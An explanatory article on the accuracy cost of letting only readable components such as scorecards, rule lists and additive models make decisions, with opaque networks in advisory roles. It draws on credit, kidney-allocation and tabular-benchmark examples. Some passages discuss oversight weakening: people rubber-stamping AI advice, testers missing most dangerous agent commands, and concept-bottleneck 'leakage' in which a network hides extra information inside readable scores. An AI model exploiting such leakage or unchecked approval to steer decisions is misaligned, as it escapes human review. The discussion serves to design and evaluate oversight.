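# The Safety Tax of Reserving Decision Authority for Legible Components

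## What does it mean to let only legible components decide, and what is the tax?

In some AI systems, only the parts that a person can read and predict make the final decisions. Neural networks may only supply information or carry out limited steps. When the networks would have decided better or with fewer resources, the system loses that advantage. AI safety researchers call this kind of loss a safety tax.

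For example, a bank might use an eight-line scorecard to decide who gets a small loan. Five years with the same employer adds 30 points, a missed payment in the past year subtracts 40, and an applicant who reaches 100 gets the loan. The bank also runs a neural network over each applicant's whole file, including bank statements and letters, to flag files that resemble past fraud. A flag by itself cannot approve or refuse anyone, but a clerk who sees one may recheck the declared income, and the scorecard then uses the corrected figures.

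The scorecard is a legible component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour a competent person can read and predict before it acts. It is also an interpretable model because it predicts who will repay. The network is an opaque model, since nobody can follow its decisions by reading the millions of learned numbers inside it. The scorecard has decision authority, the power to settle which action the bank takes. The network has an advisory role, so its output can inform a decision but can't trigger an action. Real lenders work in roughly this way. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, a weighted sum of factors turned into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason.

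### Legible, explained and verified

Lipton's strictest standard, simulatability, requires that a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. An eight-line scorecard meets this standard. Whether a model meets it depends more on its size than its type, and Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A weaker standard, decomposability, requires only that each part make sense by itself. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) classifies additive models, which add up one curve per factor, as decomposable. A person can read each curve alone, even if they need a calculator to find the total.

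Policy writers sometimes use "legibility" more loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to agents, models that choose and carry out a series of actions with tools and observe the results as they go. There it means the capacity to represent an agent's plans, tool choices and intermediate steps in terms that people can understand. An opaque model with good summaries of its steps could meet that definition, but it wouldn't be a legible component in the strict sense, because nobody could have predicted its actions by reading it.

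The summaries are after-the-fact explanations, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the standard case against relying on those. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that it can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. Even where the two models produce the same outputs, they may use different factors to reach them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a rule that uses race might imitate the model well, and the explanation would name a factor that the model never used.

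Formal verification is also distinct from legibility. It is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a stated condition on every input the proof covers. An engineer might prove that a network never approves a loan above $50,000 and still not know which smaller loans it will approve. The scorecard may have no proof and may contain a badly chosen weight, but because it is legible, the bank has a chance to spot that weight before it affects an applicant.

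A person who makes decisions, such as a loan officer, is not a legible component in the strict sense. Lipton notes that people show none of the forms of transparency he defines, and the reasons they give are explanations after the fact. The bank can still question an officer, ask for a second look and hold the officer responsible. Designs that put a person in charge belong in the comparison because they also withhold decision authority from the opaque model and may also incur the tax.

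### Five designs

The simplest design uses only an interpretable model, so the scorecard decides every file and the bank drops the network. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of rearrest that American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin compares it with a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, which predicts about equally well. Researchers may still train an opaque model beforehand to learn how much accuracy the data allow, but it is not used in individual cases.

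A legible rule can also decide the clear cases and defer the rest to another decider. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built such a system for donated kidneys in the United States. Organ agencies normally offer a kidney to patients in order of priority, and a kidney that draws many refusals may deteriorate before anyone takes it. The system estimates the chance that someone will accept within the first 100 offers. A rule favours keeping the normal order if the whole 99% confidence interval around its estimate lies above two-thirds, and offering the kidney out of order if the whole interval lies below. The system defers if neither of its two rule sets reaches a clear answer or if the two conflict. In the paper, a rule "certifies" an action in a statistical sense, not by formal proof.

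Two details of the kidney system show that the boundaries are not sharp. The system has 113 contributing rules, so a doctor can check the few that apply to one kidney but can hardly hold the whole set in mind. The deferred cases, about one in fifteen, went to XGBoost, an opaque ensemble of decision trees that stood in for human review in the study. An agency that kept this arrangement would give an opaque model decision authority over exactly the cases where the readable rules lacked the evidence to decide.

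In an advisory design, a person makes the decision after seeing the opaque model's output. At the bank, an officer would read the network's risk estimate alongside the application and then approve or refuse it. The officer can use facts the network lacks, but only if they know which facts those are. Rudin observes that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and that many may not know it is missing.

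Fixed code can handle orchestration, the choice of which step or tool comes next, and call models for bounded steps. The bank's program might use a language model to check whether an attached letter confirms the applicant's job, accept only "yes" or "no", and then follow the path that a programmer wrote for that answer. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a model built for program branches that a programmer couldn't express in code. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) presents a variant for science teaching, in which a readable graph of concepts determines what a pupil should learn next and a language model only words the explanation.

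How much authority the code keeps depends on what it delegates to the model. If a "no" about the letter takes ten points off the applicant's score, the model has supplied an input, but if it ends the application, the model has decided the loan. The design also needs someone to write the path in advance, which nobody can do completely for an open-ended task because its steps and possible situations can't all be listed beforehand.

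In the remaining design, the opaque model writes a legible program in advance, and the program decides. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, do this by running a coding model in a loop. Each round draws a sample of labelled cases, at most 100 for tables of data, and favours cases that the existing rules get wrong. The model writes one rule as a short Python function. The loop then scores the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight if it helps. To classify a new case, the finished program adds up the weights of the rules that apply and never calls a language model. On tables of data, the median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the variant and the amount of data, which is few enough to read in one sitting. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar method to screen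 company founders for venture capital investors. The protection depends on somebody reading the program before it runs, and a model can easily write one that is too long to read.

### What the tax measures

The idea of a tax comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users want. In a 2019 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", as quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*. He credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply more competent. For legible components, the tax is the gap between a system whose decisions people can predict by reading and the best system that lacks this property.

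Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Companies and governments can pay it by accepting the disadvantages of the safer system rather than deploying the less safe one, while researchers can reduce it by making safer methods perform better. These responses require different work. A newsletter summary under *ai alignment landscape*, Christiano's own post about the talk, classifies the ability to pay as part of strategy and policy. A better method for learning short rule lists, by contrast, lowers the tax without persuading anyone to pay more.

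Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. There is a performance tax if the safer model scores lower than the original on some capability. A development tax is the extra labour, computing and money needed to build the safer version. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. For the bank, these would be additional wrong decisions, the analysts' salaries while they look for eight good lines, and the weeks before the card goes live. The development tax is mostly a one-off that the bank can spread over every later loan, while the performance tax recurs with each applicant.

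Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax in computation. If the safer model needs T% more computation at run time to regain the original score, the tax is T%. Always making two attempts and keeping the better one is therefore a 100% tax. (He gives 40% for making four attempts on a tenth of tasks, but the method used in the first example gives 30%, since one of the four attempts would have happened anyway.) This measure suits language models, which often do better with more attempts, but it doesn't work for a scorecard, which returns the same total every time the bank runs it.

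For predictions, then, the tax has to be calculated from accuracy, and the same result can look small or large depending on how it is expressed. Suppose the network would get 90% of loans right if it had decision authority, and the scorecard gets 88% right. The tax is 2 percentage points, or 2.2% of the network's accuracy. But the error rate rises from 10% to 12%, which is 20% more errors. On 10,000 applications, the bank makes 1,200 mistakes instead of 1,000.

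All three figures are correct, but the number of errors is usually the best measure of harm, because the errors cause the harm. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% is again 2 points, but it triples the number of errors. None of the three measures distinguishes refusing a good applicant from lending to a bad one, so a bank that cares about the difference has to assign a cost to each.

These numbers also depend on the baseline, the unrestricted system used to measure the tax. Suppose the bank previously relied on loan officers, who got 85% right. The scorecard is 3 points more accurate than they were and makes 20% fewer errors, so the tax measured against them is negative, even though the scorecard makes 20% more errors than the network. Similarly, in the kidney study's real data, the single decision tree was 2.7 points less accurate than XGBoost but 4.9 points more accurate than the calibrated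 clinical score. The bank can decide whether to adopt the scorecard at all by comparing it with past practice, but to measure the safety tax, it has to compare the scorecard with the best less safe system it could actually have used.

The legible model in the comparison should also be chosen carefully. Rudin objects to comparing a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep learning model and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate. The gap found that way combines accuracy lost to legibility with accuracy lost to using an older method.

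### Authority on paper and authority in fact

The designs so far assume that whoever holds the right to decide actually decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, showed why this often fails among people. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss learns this, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate does, she approves whatever he proposes, and she is right to, because their interests partly agree and choosing without information could turn out much worse.

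The subordinate's proposal therefore goes through with probability (1 − E)e. The boss could overrule him in every case, but if E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, she makes the choice herself 10% of the time and approves his choice 81% of the time. In the other 9%, nothing happens. Overload and urgency lower E further, and a loan officer with a long queue and a confident-looking score faces both.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to a person working with an AI. As the AI improves, the person gains less from investigating and puts in less effort, even if they keep the right to decide. Influence can also shift before anyone makes a recommendation. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal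 sign-off.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has addressed this problem in a lending case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores to banks, which formally make the loan decisions. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the banks give it a "determining role" (see the court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). It relied on a finding of fact, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023), that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

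Frequent agreement doesn't prove that the adviser has taken over, though, because the advice may be good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests, most of which are probably harmless. Planted errors are a better test, and paid testers in the same report stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), real approval requires that the person be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation.

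A legible component can also hand a decision to an opaque model. Anyone can read the rule "approve if the network's score is above 0.7", but it leaves the whole decision to the network. Its measured performance tax would be zero, because it reproduces the network's choices exactly. The same is true of an officer who always follows the network's advice. A low measured tax may therefore mean that the legible part decides nearly as well as the opaque model, or that the opaque model is still deciding. Establishing which is true requires cases in which the legible part and the model would have chosen differently, and a record of which choice the bank carried out, because accuracy figures alone are not enough.

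## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose in prediction?

On tabular data with uncertain outcomes, such as loan files, interpretable models are usually only slightly less accurate than older opaque methods, and sometimes just as accurate. The gap is larger against a newer kind of neural network that now leads the benchmarks for tabular data. Photographs and free text are even harder for interpretable models, because nobody can write a short rule that identifies what is in a photograph from its pixels, for example. The safety tax is easiest to measure in prediction, since researchers can run a scorecard and a neural network on the same past cases and compare their errors.

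### Why a simple model can match a complex one

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. In 2001 he named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work with a precise version. Take a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data. If f* is the model with the lowest error, the Rashomon set contains every model f for which

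L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where θ is a small margin that the analyst picks. If the best model is wrong on 10% of cases and θ is 0.01, every model with at most 11% errors belongs to the set.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argues that a large Rashomon set tends to contain simple models. The paper treats models as points in a space, where two models are close if they give similar outputs, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance r. Any ball of radius r that fits inside the Rashomon set and is centred on a complex model therefore contains a simple model too. Because that simple model is in the Rashomon set, it is nearly as accurate as the best complex one. A set with room for four such balls that don't overlap contains at least four good simple models, while a set too small for one ball may contain none.

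Rudin and colleagues report that a single decision tree about five levels deep often matches a boosted ensemble (many small trees whose outputs add up) on tabular data. They point out that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to one deeper tree, and that shallow trees approximate deeper ones well if the deeper ones haven't overfitted.

Additive models are more restricted. Suppose a drug helps patients who have exactly one of two gene variants and harms everyone else. If each variant occurs independently in half the population, neither gene predicts anything alone, so a model that adds a separate curve for each gene can't predict who will benefit. Adding a term for the pair solves this, but the same problem returns when the effect depends on three genes in this way. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose performance on datasets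 where such high-order interactions dominate, but they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

### Why noisy outcomes help

An outcome is noisy when the recorded facts don't fully determine it. For example, two loan applicants with identical files may borrow the same amount, and one may repay while the other falls ill and can't.

Random noise in the recorded outcomes brings models' error rates closer together. Suppose noise reverses each outcome with probability ρ. A model's error rate then goes from e to e + ρ(1 − 2e). With ρ = 0.2, a 10% error rate becomes 26%, and a 15% error rate becomes 29%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so more models fit within the same margin θ. The worse model goes from making 50% more errors than the better one to making about 12% more.

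Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route from noise to simplicity, in four steps. Noise first raises the variance of a model's errors, which is p(1 − p) for a model that is wrong at rate p. In the example above, the better model's variance goes from 0.09 to about 0.19. Higher variance makes a limited sample less reliable, so a model's true error can exceed its training error by more. Their bound on that excess includes the term

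√((2σ²/n) · log(|R|/δ))

where σ² is the largest variance among the good models, n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of good models and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Doubling the variance makes this term about 41% larger.

In the third step, the analyst sees the overfitting in tests on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. In the fourth step, a larger fraction of the models in that simpler class perform nearly as well as the best one, and the packing argument then suggests that an even simpler model may do as well. Semenova and colleagues prove this last step for decision trees under stated assumptions and observe it on 19 datasets. They aim to show that each step is reasonable in some natural setting, which is weaker than proving that every noisy dataset has a good simple model.

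Analysts can also use the theory to decide whether to search for an interpretable model. Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several unrelated algorithms all reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is likely to succeed. This test is useful because the search can be much harder than running a few standard methods.

The argument weakens as outcomes become more predictable. If a complicated function determines every outcome exactly, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. This happens when someone trains a simple model to imitate an opaque one, and Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability there even if none exists for the original outcomes. Rudin (2025) also remarks in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for non-noisy problems. A photograph of a chair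 always shows a chair, for example, and very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. But low noise doesn't guarantee a large loss of accuracy. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the classes lie far apart.

How noisy an outcome is also depends on the model's inputs. A repayment that looks random from the eight lines of a scorecard may be more predictable for a network that uses three years of bank statements. Most benchmarks give both models the same columns, so they don't measure what the opaque model could gain from data that a scorecard can't use.

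### The FICO credit data

In 2018 FICO released credit histories for a competition to explain opaque models. The task was to predict default from 23 facts about each person. Rudin and colleagues say the organisers didn't believe an accurate interpretable model existed for these data.

The opaque models did no better than the interpretable ones. Over ten test folds, boosted trees got 72.3% right, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, and the best opaque method, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, 72.7%. Among the interpretable models, logistic regression got 73.1%, and a model that first scores groups of related facts and then combines the group scores got 73.8%, the highest of all. Results varied by about 2 points between folds, so the ranking means little. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%, and the algorithm found it in only 8.1 seconds.

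On 1,000 applicants, the small tree would make about 280 mistakes and the support vector machine 273, so the tree's tax is 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, or roughly 3% more errors. The two-layer model's tax is negative because it would make only 262 mistakes, fewer than the support vector machine.

These data suit the theory well, because even the best model is wrong about more than a quarter of the people, in a balanced group where guessing would get half right. Rudin and colleagues note that the group seems to be an especially difficult, high-risk part of the population. A bank's whole pool of applicants includes many easy cases, so the accuracy gap there could be different. The comparison also leaves out tabular foundation models, which are now the strongest opaque models.

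### Results across many datasets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned each model extensively and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 model runs. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. This means only that more interpretable models aren't always less accurate, so they could still have lost accuracy on several of the twenty datasets.

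*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reached a similar result with a much larger collection. It pooled 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent advantage for either type of model on the most common measures. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more predictors, but their lead narrowed over time.

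*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers more kinds of interpretable model. Billa and colleagues ran sixteen methods on 216 real datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for predicting a yes or no. They allowed up to 50 tuning trials for each method on each dataset and limited decision trees to six levels to keep them readable. The study has no opaque baseline, so it can't by itself measure how much accuracy interpretable models lose, but it does show how much the choice of interpretable model matters.

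For predicting numbers, the choice of interpretable model matters a lot. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which build one curve per factor out of many small trees and can add terms for pairs of factors, performed best along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Billa and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. Plain linear models did much worse. A person can work through a short formula by hand, so meeting this stricter standard of legibility sacrificed little accuracy here compared with using an EBM. The formulas did relatively worse on larger datasets, probably because the method penalised complexity too heavily.

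For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and the results of most other methods overlapped. Attempts to predict which method would perform best from a dataset's size, balance and other properties mostly failed, so a bank has to try several interpretable models on its own data.

Some studies find more than a negligible loss. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025), which covers the same industry as the FICO example, describes a trade-off between the interpretability of logistic regression and the higher accuracy of tree ensembles. The single tree in the kidney study also performed worse than XGBoost.

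Summaries of this literature can make the loss sound smaller than it is. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Predictive power could mean the reduction in errors compared with guessing. In that case, if guessing is wrong half the time and the complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model with 90% of the complex model's power is wrong 14% of the time, so it makes 40% more errors than the complex model.

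### The new tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons used boosted trees or ordinary neural networks as the opaque model. Tabular foundation models have since become the leading models. Developers train these neural networks in advance on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones. Given a new table, such a network reads the rows with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the others without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 29 million learned numbers. It is even less legible than an ordinary network, since its prediction for one applicant also depends on which past applicants are in the table it reads.

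TabArena, a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating, is the main place to compare these models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. The first version compared 16 models, including linear models and EBMs.

TabArena rates models by Elo, a system best known from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every pair of models, and the difference in their ratings predicts which one wins. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. Elo doesn't count the size of a win, so a model that is only slightly better than the others on every dataset gets a very high rating. The leaderboard therefore also reports improvability, which is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, calculated for each dataset and then averaged.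 If a scorecard's error on a dataset is 0.20 and the best method's is 0.15, the scorecard's improvability on that dataset is 25%.

Cheng and colleagues publish full tables from October 2026, both for TabArena and for BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets. BeyondArena includes tests on later time periods and on new groups as well as random splits. It has no EBM, but it does have linear models:

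| Method on BeyondArena | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model, default settings) | 1,429 | 7.8% |
| RealMLP (neural network, tuned and ensembled) | 1,225 | 15.5% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, tuned and ensembled) | 1,113 | 19.0% |
| Random forest (tuned and ensembled) | 951 | 23.5% |
| Linear model (tuned and ensembled) | 908 | 29.0% |

The linear model is 521 points behind Kumo-Tabular, so the foundation model should win on about 95% of datasets. It is 205 points behind XGBoost and should still beat it on almost a quarter of datasets. These gaps don't directly measure how many more loan decisions would be wrong. TabArena, for example, scores yes-or-no tasks by how well a model ranks the cases, and a better ranking may or may not change who gets approved.

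For EBMs the evidence is less direct. None of the 39 highest-rated entries on TabArena, out of 99, is an EBM or a linear model. If the leaderboard still includes the EBM from its first version, that EBM's rating is below about 1,338, while Kumo-Tabular leads with 1,957. The difference of more than 600 points implies odds of at least 35 to 1 that Kumo-Tabular beats the EBM on any one dataset. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a bank would lose by using an EBM, and the gap in error could be much smaller than the ratings suggest.

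The gap has probably widened since 2025. Among the models that were already in TabArena's first version, RealMLP has the lowest improvability on BeyondArena. If the averages in the table behaved like results on a single dataset, the linear model's error would be about 19% higher than RealMLP's and about 30% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. This conversion is rough because averages of ratios don't combine exactly, but the direction is clear. RealMLP now scores 1,476 on TabArena, almost 500 points below the leader. Because the opaque baseline has improved, a scorecard that was within a point of the best known model in 2024 may now trail by more.

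Neural networks now lead comfortably on TabArena, which admits only datasets from real random processes. This counts against the strong claim in Rudin's 2025 article that neural networks haven't made a dent on many noisy problems "because they can't". But the claim may still hold for the noisiest problems. Cheng and colleagues say that their training procedure removes synthetic tables with too little signal, and they warn that this could hurt their model on noisy real data. The leaderboards group datasets by size, task and type of feature but not by noise, so the averages don't show whether data on loans and rearrests are an exception.

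### Hard datasets and unequal effort

An average loss can combine no loss on some datasets with a severe loss on others. The linear model's ranks on BeyondArena suggest that it is near the top on some datasets and far behind on others. Its average rank is 31.0 out of 41, slightly worse than the tuned random forest's 29.2, but its harmonic mean rank is better, at 18.5 against 23.2. The harmonic mean gives more weight to very good ranks. (A method that comes first once and fortieth once has an average rank of 20.5 but a harmonic mean of about 2.) A bank can't tell from the average which kind of dataset it has, and a regulator who relied on the average would approve some scorecards that are much less accurate than the alternatives.

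Unequal tuning can also produce or remove a gap. An earlier study found that IGANN, an additive model built from small neural networks, could outperform EBMs. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa and colleagues often found the opposite, which they attribute to a setting in the earlier study that stopped EBMs from using any pairs of factors. A poor choice of settings could also make interpretable models in general look less accurate than they are.

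Tuning doesn't explain the gap to the foundation models, however, because Kumo-Tabular ran with default settings, while the linear model in the table was tuned and blended from several versions. For models other than foundation models, TabArena's standard procedure also averages eight versions trained on different parts of the data. An average of eight linear formulas is still a linear formula, but an average of eight different trees is no longer a small tree, so a single readable model may score lower than its leaderboard entry.

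Old algorithms are a related problem. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, the 1984 tree method, rarely finds a model inside the Rashomon set, while newer methods search for the best small tree directly. Billa and colleagues found less difference in accuracy, with ordinary trees doing slightly better than GOSDT, one of the newer methods. GOSDT's trees were much smaller but took about a hundred times as long to train. For a model that a bank trains once a year, the extra training time is a small development tax for a tree that its staff can read.

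Benchmarks hold the data fixed, so they don't measure how much a legible model helps people improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On the fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But the engineers could read the simple models and spot false assumptions and errors in the data, and correcting these improved performance significantly. The project's most accurate predictors were sparse models that came out of this process. This is a single project, described by a researcher who advocates interpretable models, and a team could in principle train an opaque model on the corrected data. Still, if nobody would have found the errors without a readable model, a comparison on fixed data overstates the accuracy lost by using one.

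### When an additive model is too long to read

The best interpretable models in these benchmarks are often additive models, and some of these are interpretable only in a loose sense. With 23 factors there are 253 possible pairs of them, and an EBM that used many of those pairs would have far more terms than anyone could keep in mind, even if each term made sense in a chart. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) says only that additive models with pairs preserve "a degree of interpretability".

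In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), the most accurate additive models on two datasets with more than 4,000 columns were versions with the setting 500, apparently the number of columns they keep. Versions with the setting 50 did worse than other additive models. Even fifty curves would be a lot for a loan officer to read, and five hundred would be far too many.

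Researchers don't agree on how to measure readability, which makes it hard to adjust accuracy comparisons for differences in it. Billa and colleagues were surprised that decision trees scored low on interpretability under the criteria of Kruschel and colleagues, and they decline to compare readability across different kinds of model. Rudin uses a practical standard, that the model should fit on an index card or a piece of paper. One sparse additive model for the FICO data meets this standard, with 11 factors and no pairs of factors. Its accuracy of 72.3% equals that of the boosted trees.

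Published results for large EBMs therefore don't show how much accuracy a scorecard would lose. The bank first has to decide how long a model its staff can check, then measure the loss at that length. Rudin and colleagues recommend finding out what opaque models can achieve on the data, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods. Foundation models make it quicker to find out what opaque models can achieve, because they need no tuning.

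### Images and text

A scorecard needs meaningful inputs, such as years in a job. An image contains only pixel brightness values, and a rule about single pixels would be neither accurate nor readable, so designers first have to turn the image into concepts that people use.

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two stages. To build one that grades knee X-rays for arthritis, doctors first choose concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow gap between the bones, and label a set of X-rays with them. A neural network trained on these labels scores each new X-ray on every concept. A legible rule, such as a weighted sum, then turns the scores into a grade without using the image. A doctor who disagrees with the bone spur score can correct it and immediately see how the grade changes.

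The design can lose accuracy at both stages. The doctors' list may leave out a visual sign that an unrestricted network would have used. The first network's mistakes also add up. If it gets each of five concepts right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 77% of the time, although not every mistake changes the grade. Labelling thousands of images with concepts also costs money, which is a development tax. But if the concepts capture everything relevant to the grade and the network detects them well, there may be no loss of accuracy. Rudin argues that some forms of interpretability are possible in computer vision without losing accuracy, but accepts that deep learning has major performance gains in that field and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

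Only the second stage is a legible component. If the rule is "severe if the gap is narrow and there are bone spurs", an opaque network still decides whether the gap is narrow. Nobody can predict the network's answer by reading the network, but a doctor can check the answer against the X-ray. Most of the numbers inside an ordinary network can't be checked this way. How much authority people keep under this design depends on whether anyone makes those checks.

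A low measured tax can be misleading because of a problem called leakage. Concept scores are usually decimals. If developers train both stages together to predict the grade, the network can learn to encode information unrelated to the concepts in small differences between scores. For example, a score of 0.83 for bone spurs instead of 0.81 might carry information about the patient's age. The system keeps its accuracy, but the readable rule no longer means what it appears to mean. Developers can reduce leakage by training the stages separately or by rounding each score to yes or no. Any accuracy lost by doing so is part of the tax.

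The bank could take a similar approach to text by asking a language model whether a letter mentions a job loss, whether it confirms a salary and whether the sender is a real employer, then passing the three answers to the scorecard. A clerk can easily check the answers against the letter, which is much simpler than making the language model itself readable. But the scorecard then misses anything in the letter that nobody thought to ask about. If the letter says that the applicant's employer is about to close, and none of the three questions covers that, the scorecard will approve the loan without taking it into account.

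## What does it cost if a legible rule decides and passes on the hard cases?

In the kidney study by Pollack and colleagues, readable rules decided 93.5% of cases, and the whole system's mistakes cost 9.1% more than those of the best opaque model. But that opaque model decided the other 6.5%, so the 9.1% figure doesn't measure the effect of keeping opaque models out of the decision entirely. A rule that can defer avoids the cases where its evidence is weak, and how much this reduces the cost of mistakes depends on who or what decides those cases instead.

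### Two mistakes and a threshold

For each kidney, an organ agency either keeps to the normal order of patients or leaves it. If nobody would accept the kidney within the first 100 offers, keeping the order risks wasting it. Pollack and colleagues give this mistake a cost of 1. If somebody would have accepted, leaving the order passes over patients with higher priority for no benefit, which costs β. With p as the probability of acceptance within 100 offers, the expected costs are:

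- keeping the order: 1 − p
- leaving the order: βp

Keeping the order does less expected harm when p is above 1/(1 + β). The study's main results use β = 0.5, which makes a wasted kidney twice as bad as an unfair offer and puts the threshold at 2/3. β can't be estimated from data, because it reflects how much the agency values fairness compared with saving kidneys.

### When a rule may decide

The system has two interpretable models. One is a decision tree, which places each kidney in exactly one leaf. The other is a set of 80 if-then rules that an algorithm selected from a random forest, which has too many trees for a person to read. These rules overlap, and some kidneys match none of them.

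Pollack and colleagues learned the rules from about 100,000 past kidneys and checked them on 21,573 others. Suppose n of those others match a rule, and patients accepted a share q of them within 100 offers. The rule's 99% interval, known as a Wilson interval, is

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is about 2.58. If patients accepted 80 of 100 matching kidneys, the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.88. All of it lies above 2/3, so the rule certifies keeping the order. If they accepted 40 of 50, the rate is the same, but the interval widens to between 0.62 and 0.91. It now includes the threshold, and the rule abstains.

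When several forest rules match a kidney, the system takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound among them, so one conflicting rule is enough to make the whole set abstain. A kidney that matches no forest rule gets an interval from 0 to 1, which always results in abstention.

The system acts if both models certify the same action, or if one certifies and the other abstains. Otherwise it defers.

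An interval describes a group of kidneys, not any single kidney. If the true acceptance rate in a group is 80%, keeping the order will be wrong for a fifth of that group, no matter how many past kidneys support the rule.

### One kidney through the procedure

For example, a kidney has a quality score of 35%, on a scale where lower is better. The donor's last creatinine reading was 3.0 mg/dL, high enough to suggest poor kidney function, and the sodium reading was 145.

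The tree puts this kidney in a leaf whose interval, 0.557 to 0.786, includes 2/3, so the tree abstains. One forest rule matches, with an interval of 0.788 to 0.882, and it certifies keeping the order. The tree certified no conflicting action, so the agency keeps the order. Without that forest rule, both models would have abstained and the system would have deferred.

Suppose the agency cares less about the order and sets β to 0.25, which raises the threshold to 0.8. The tree's interval lies entirely below 0.8, so it certifies leaving the order. The forest rule's interval includes 0.8, so it abstains. The decision reverses even though the medical evidence is the same, and anyone with the two intervals can work out why.

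### Results on 21,574 kidneys

Pollack and colleagues tested all the models on another 21,574 kidneys. The tree alone got 78.8% right, the full random forest 80.1%, and XGBoost 81.5%. The tree made about 580 more mistakes than XGBoost, and its total error, weighted by the two costs, was about 15% higher. The tree never defers, so the 15% does measure the added error when a legible component decides every case.

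The combined system did better than the tree, with 80.2% right and an average cost 9.1% above XGBoost's. Its extra cost was very uneven:

| Who certified the action | Share of kidneys | Average cost, combined system | Average cost, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Tree only | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Forest rules only | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Neither, or conflict (deferred) | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 |
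| All kidneys | 100% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

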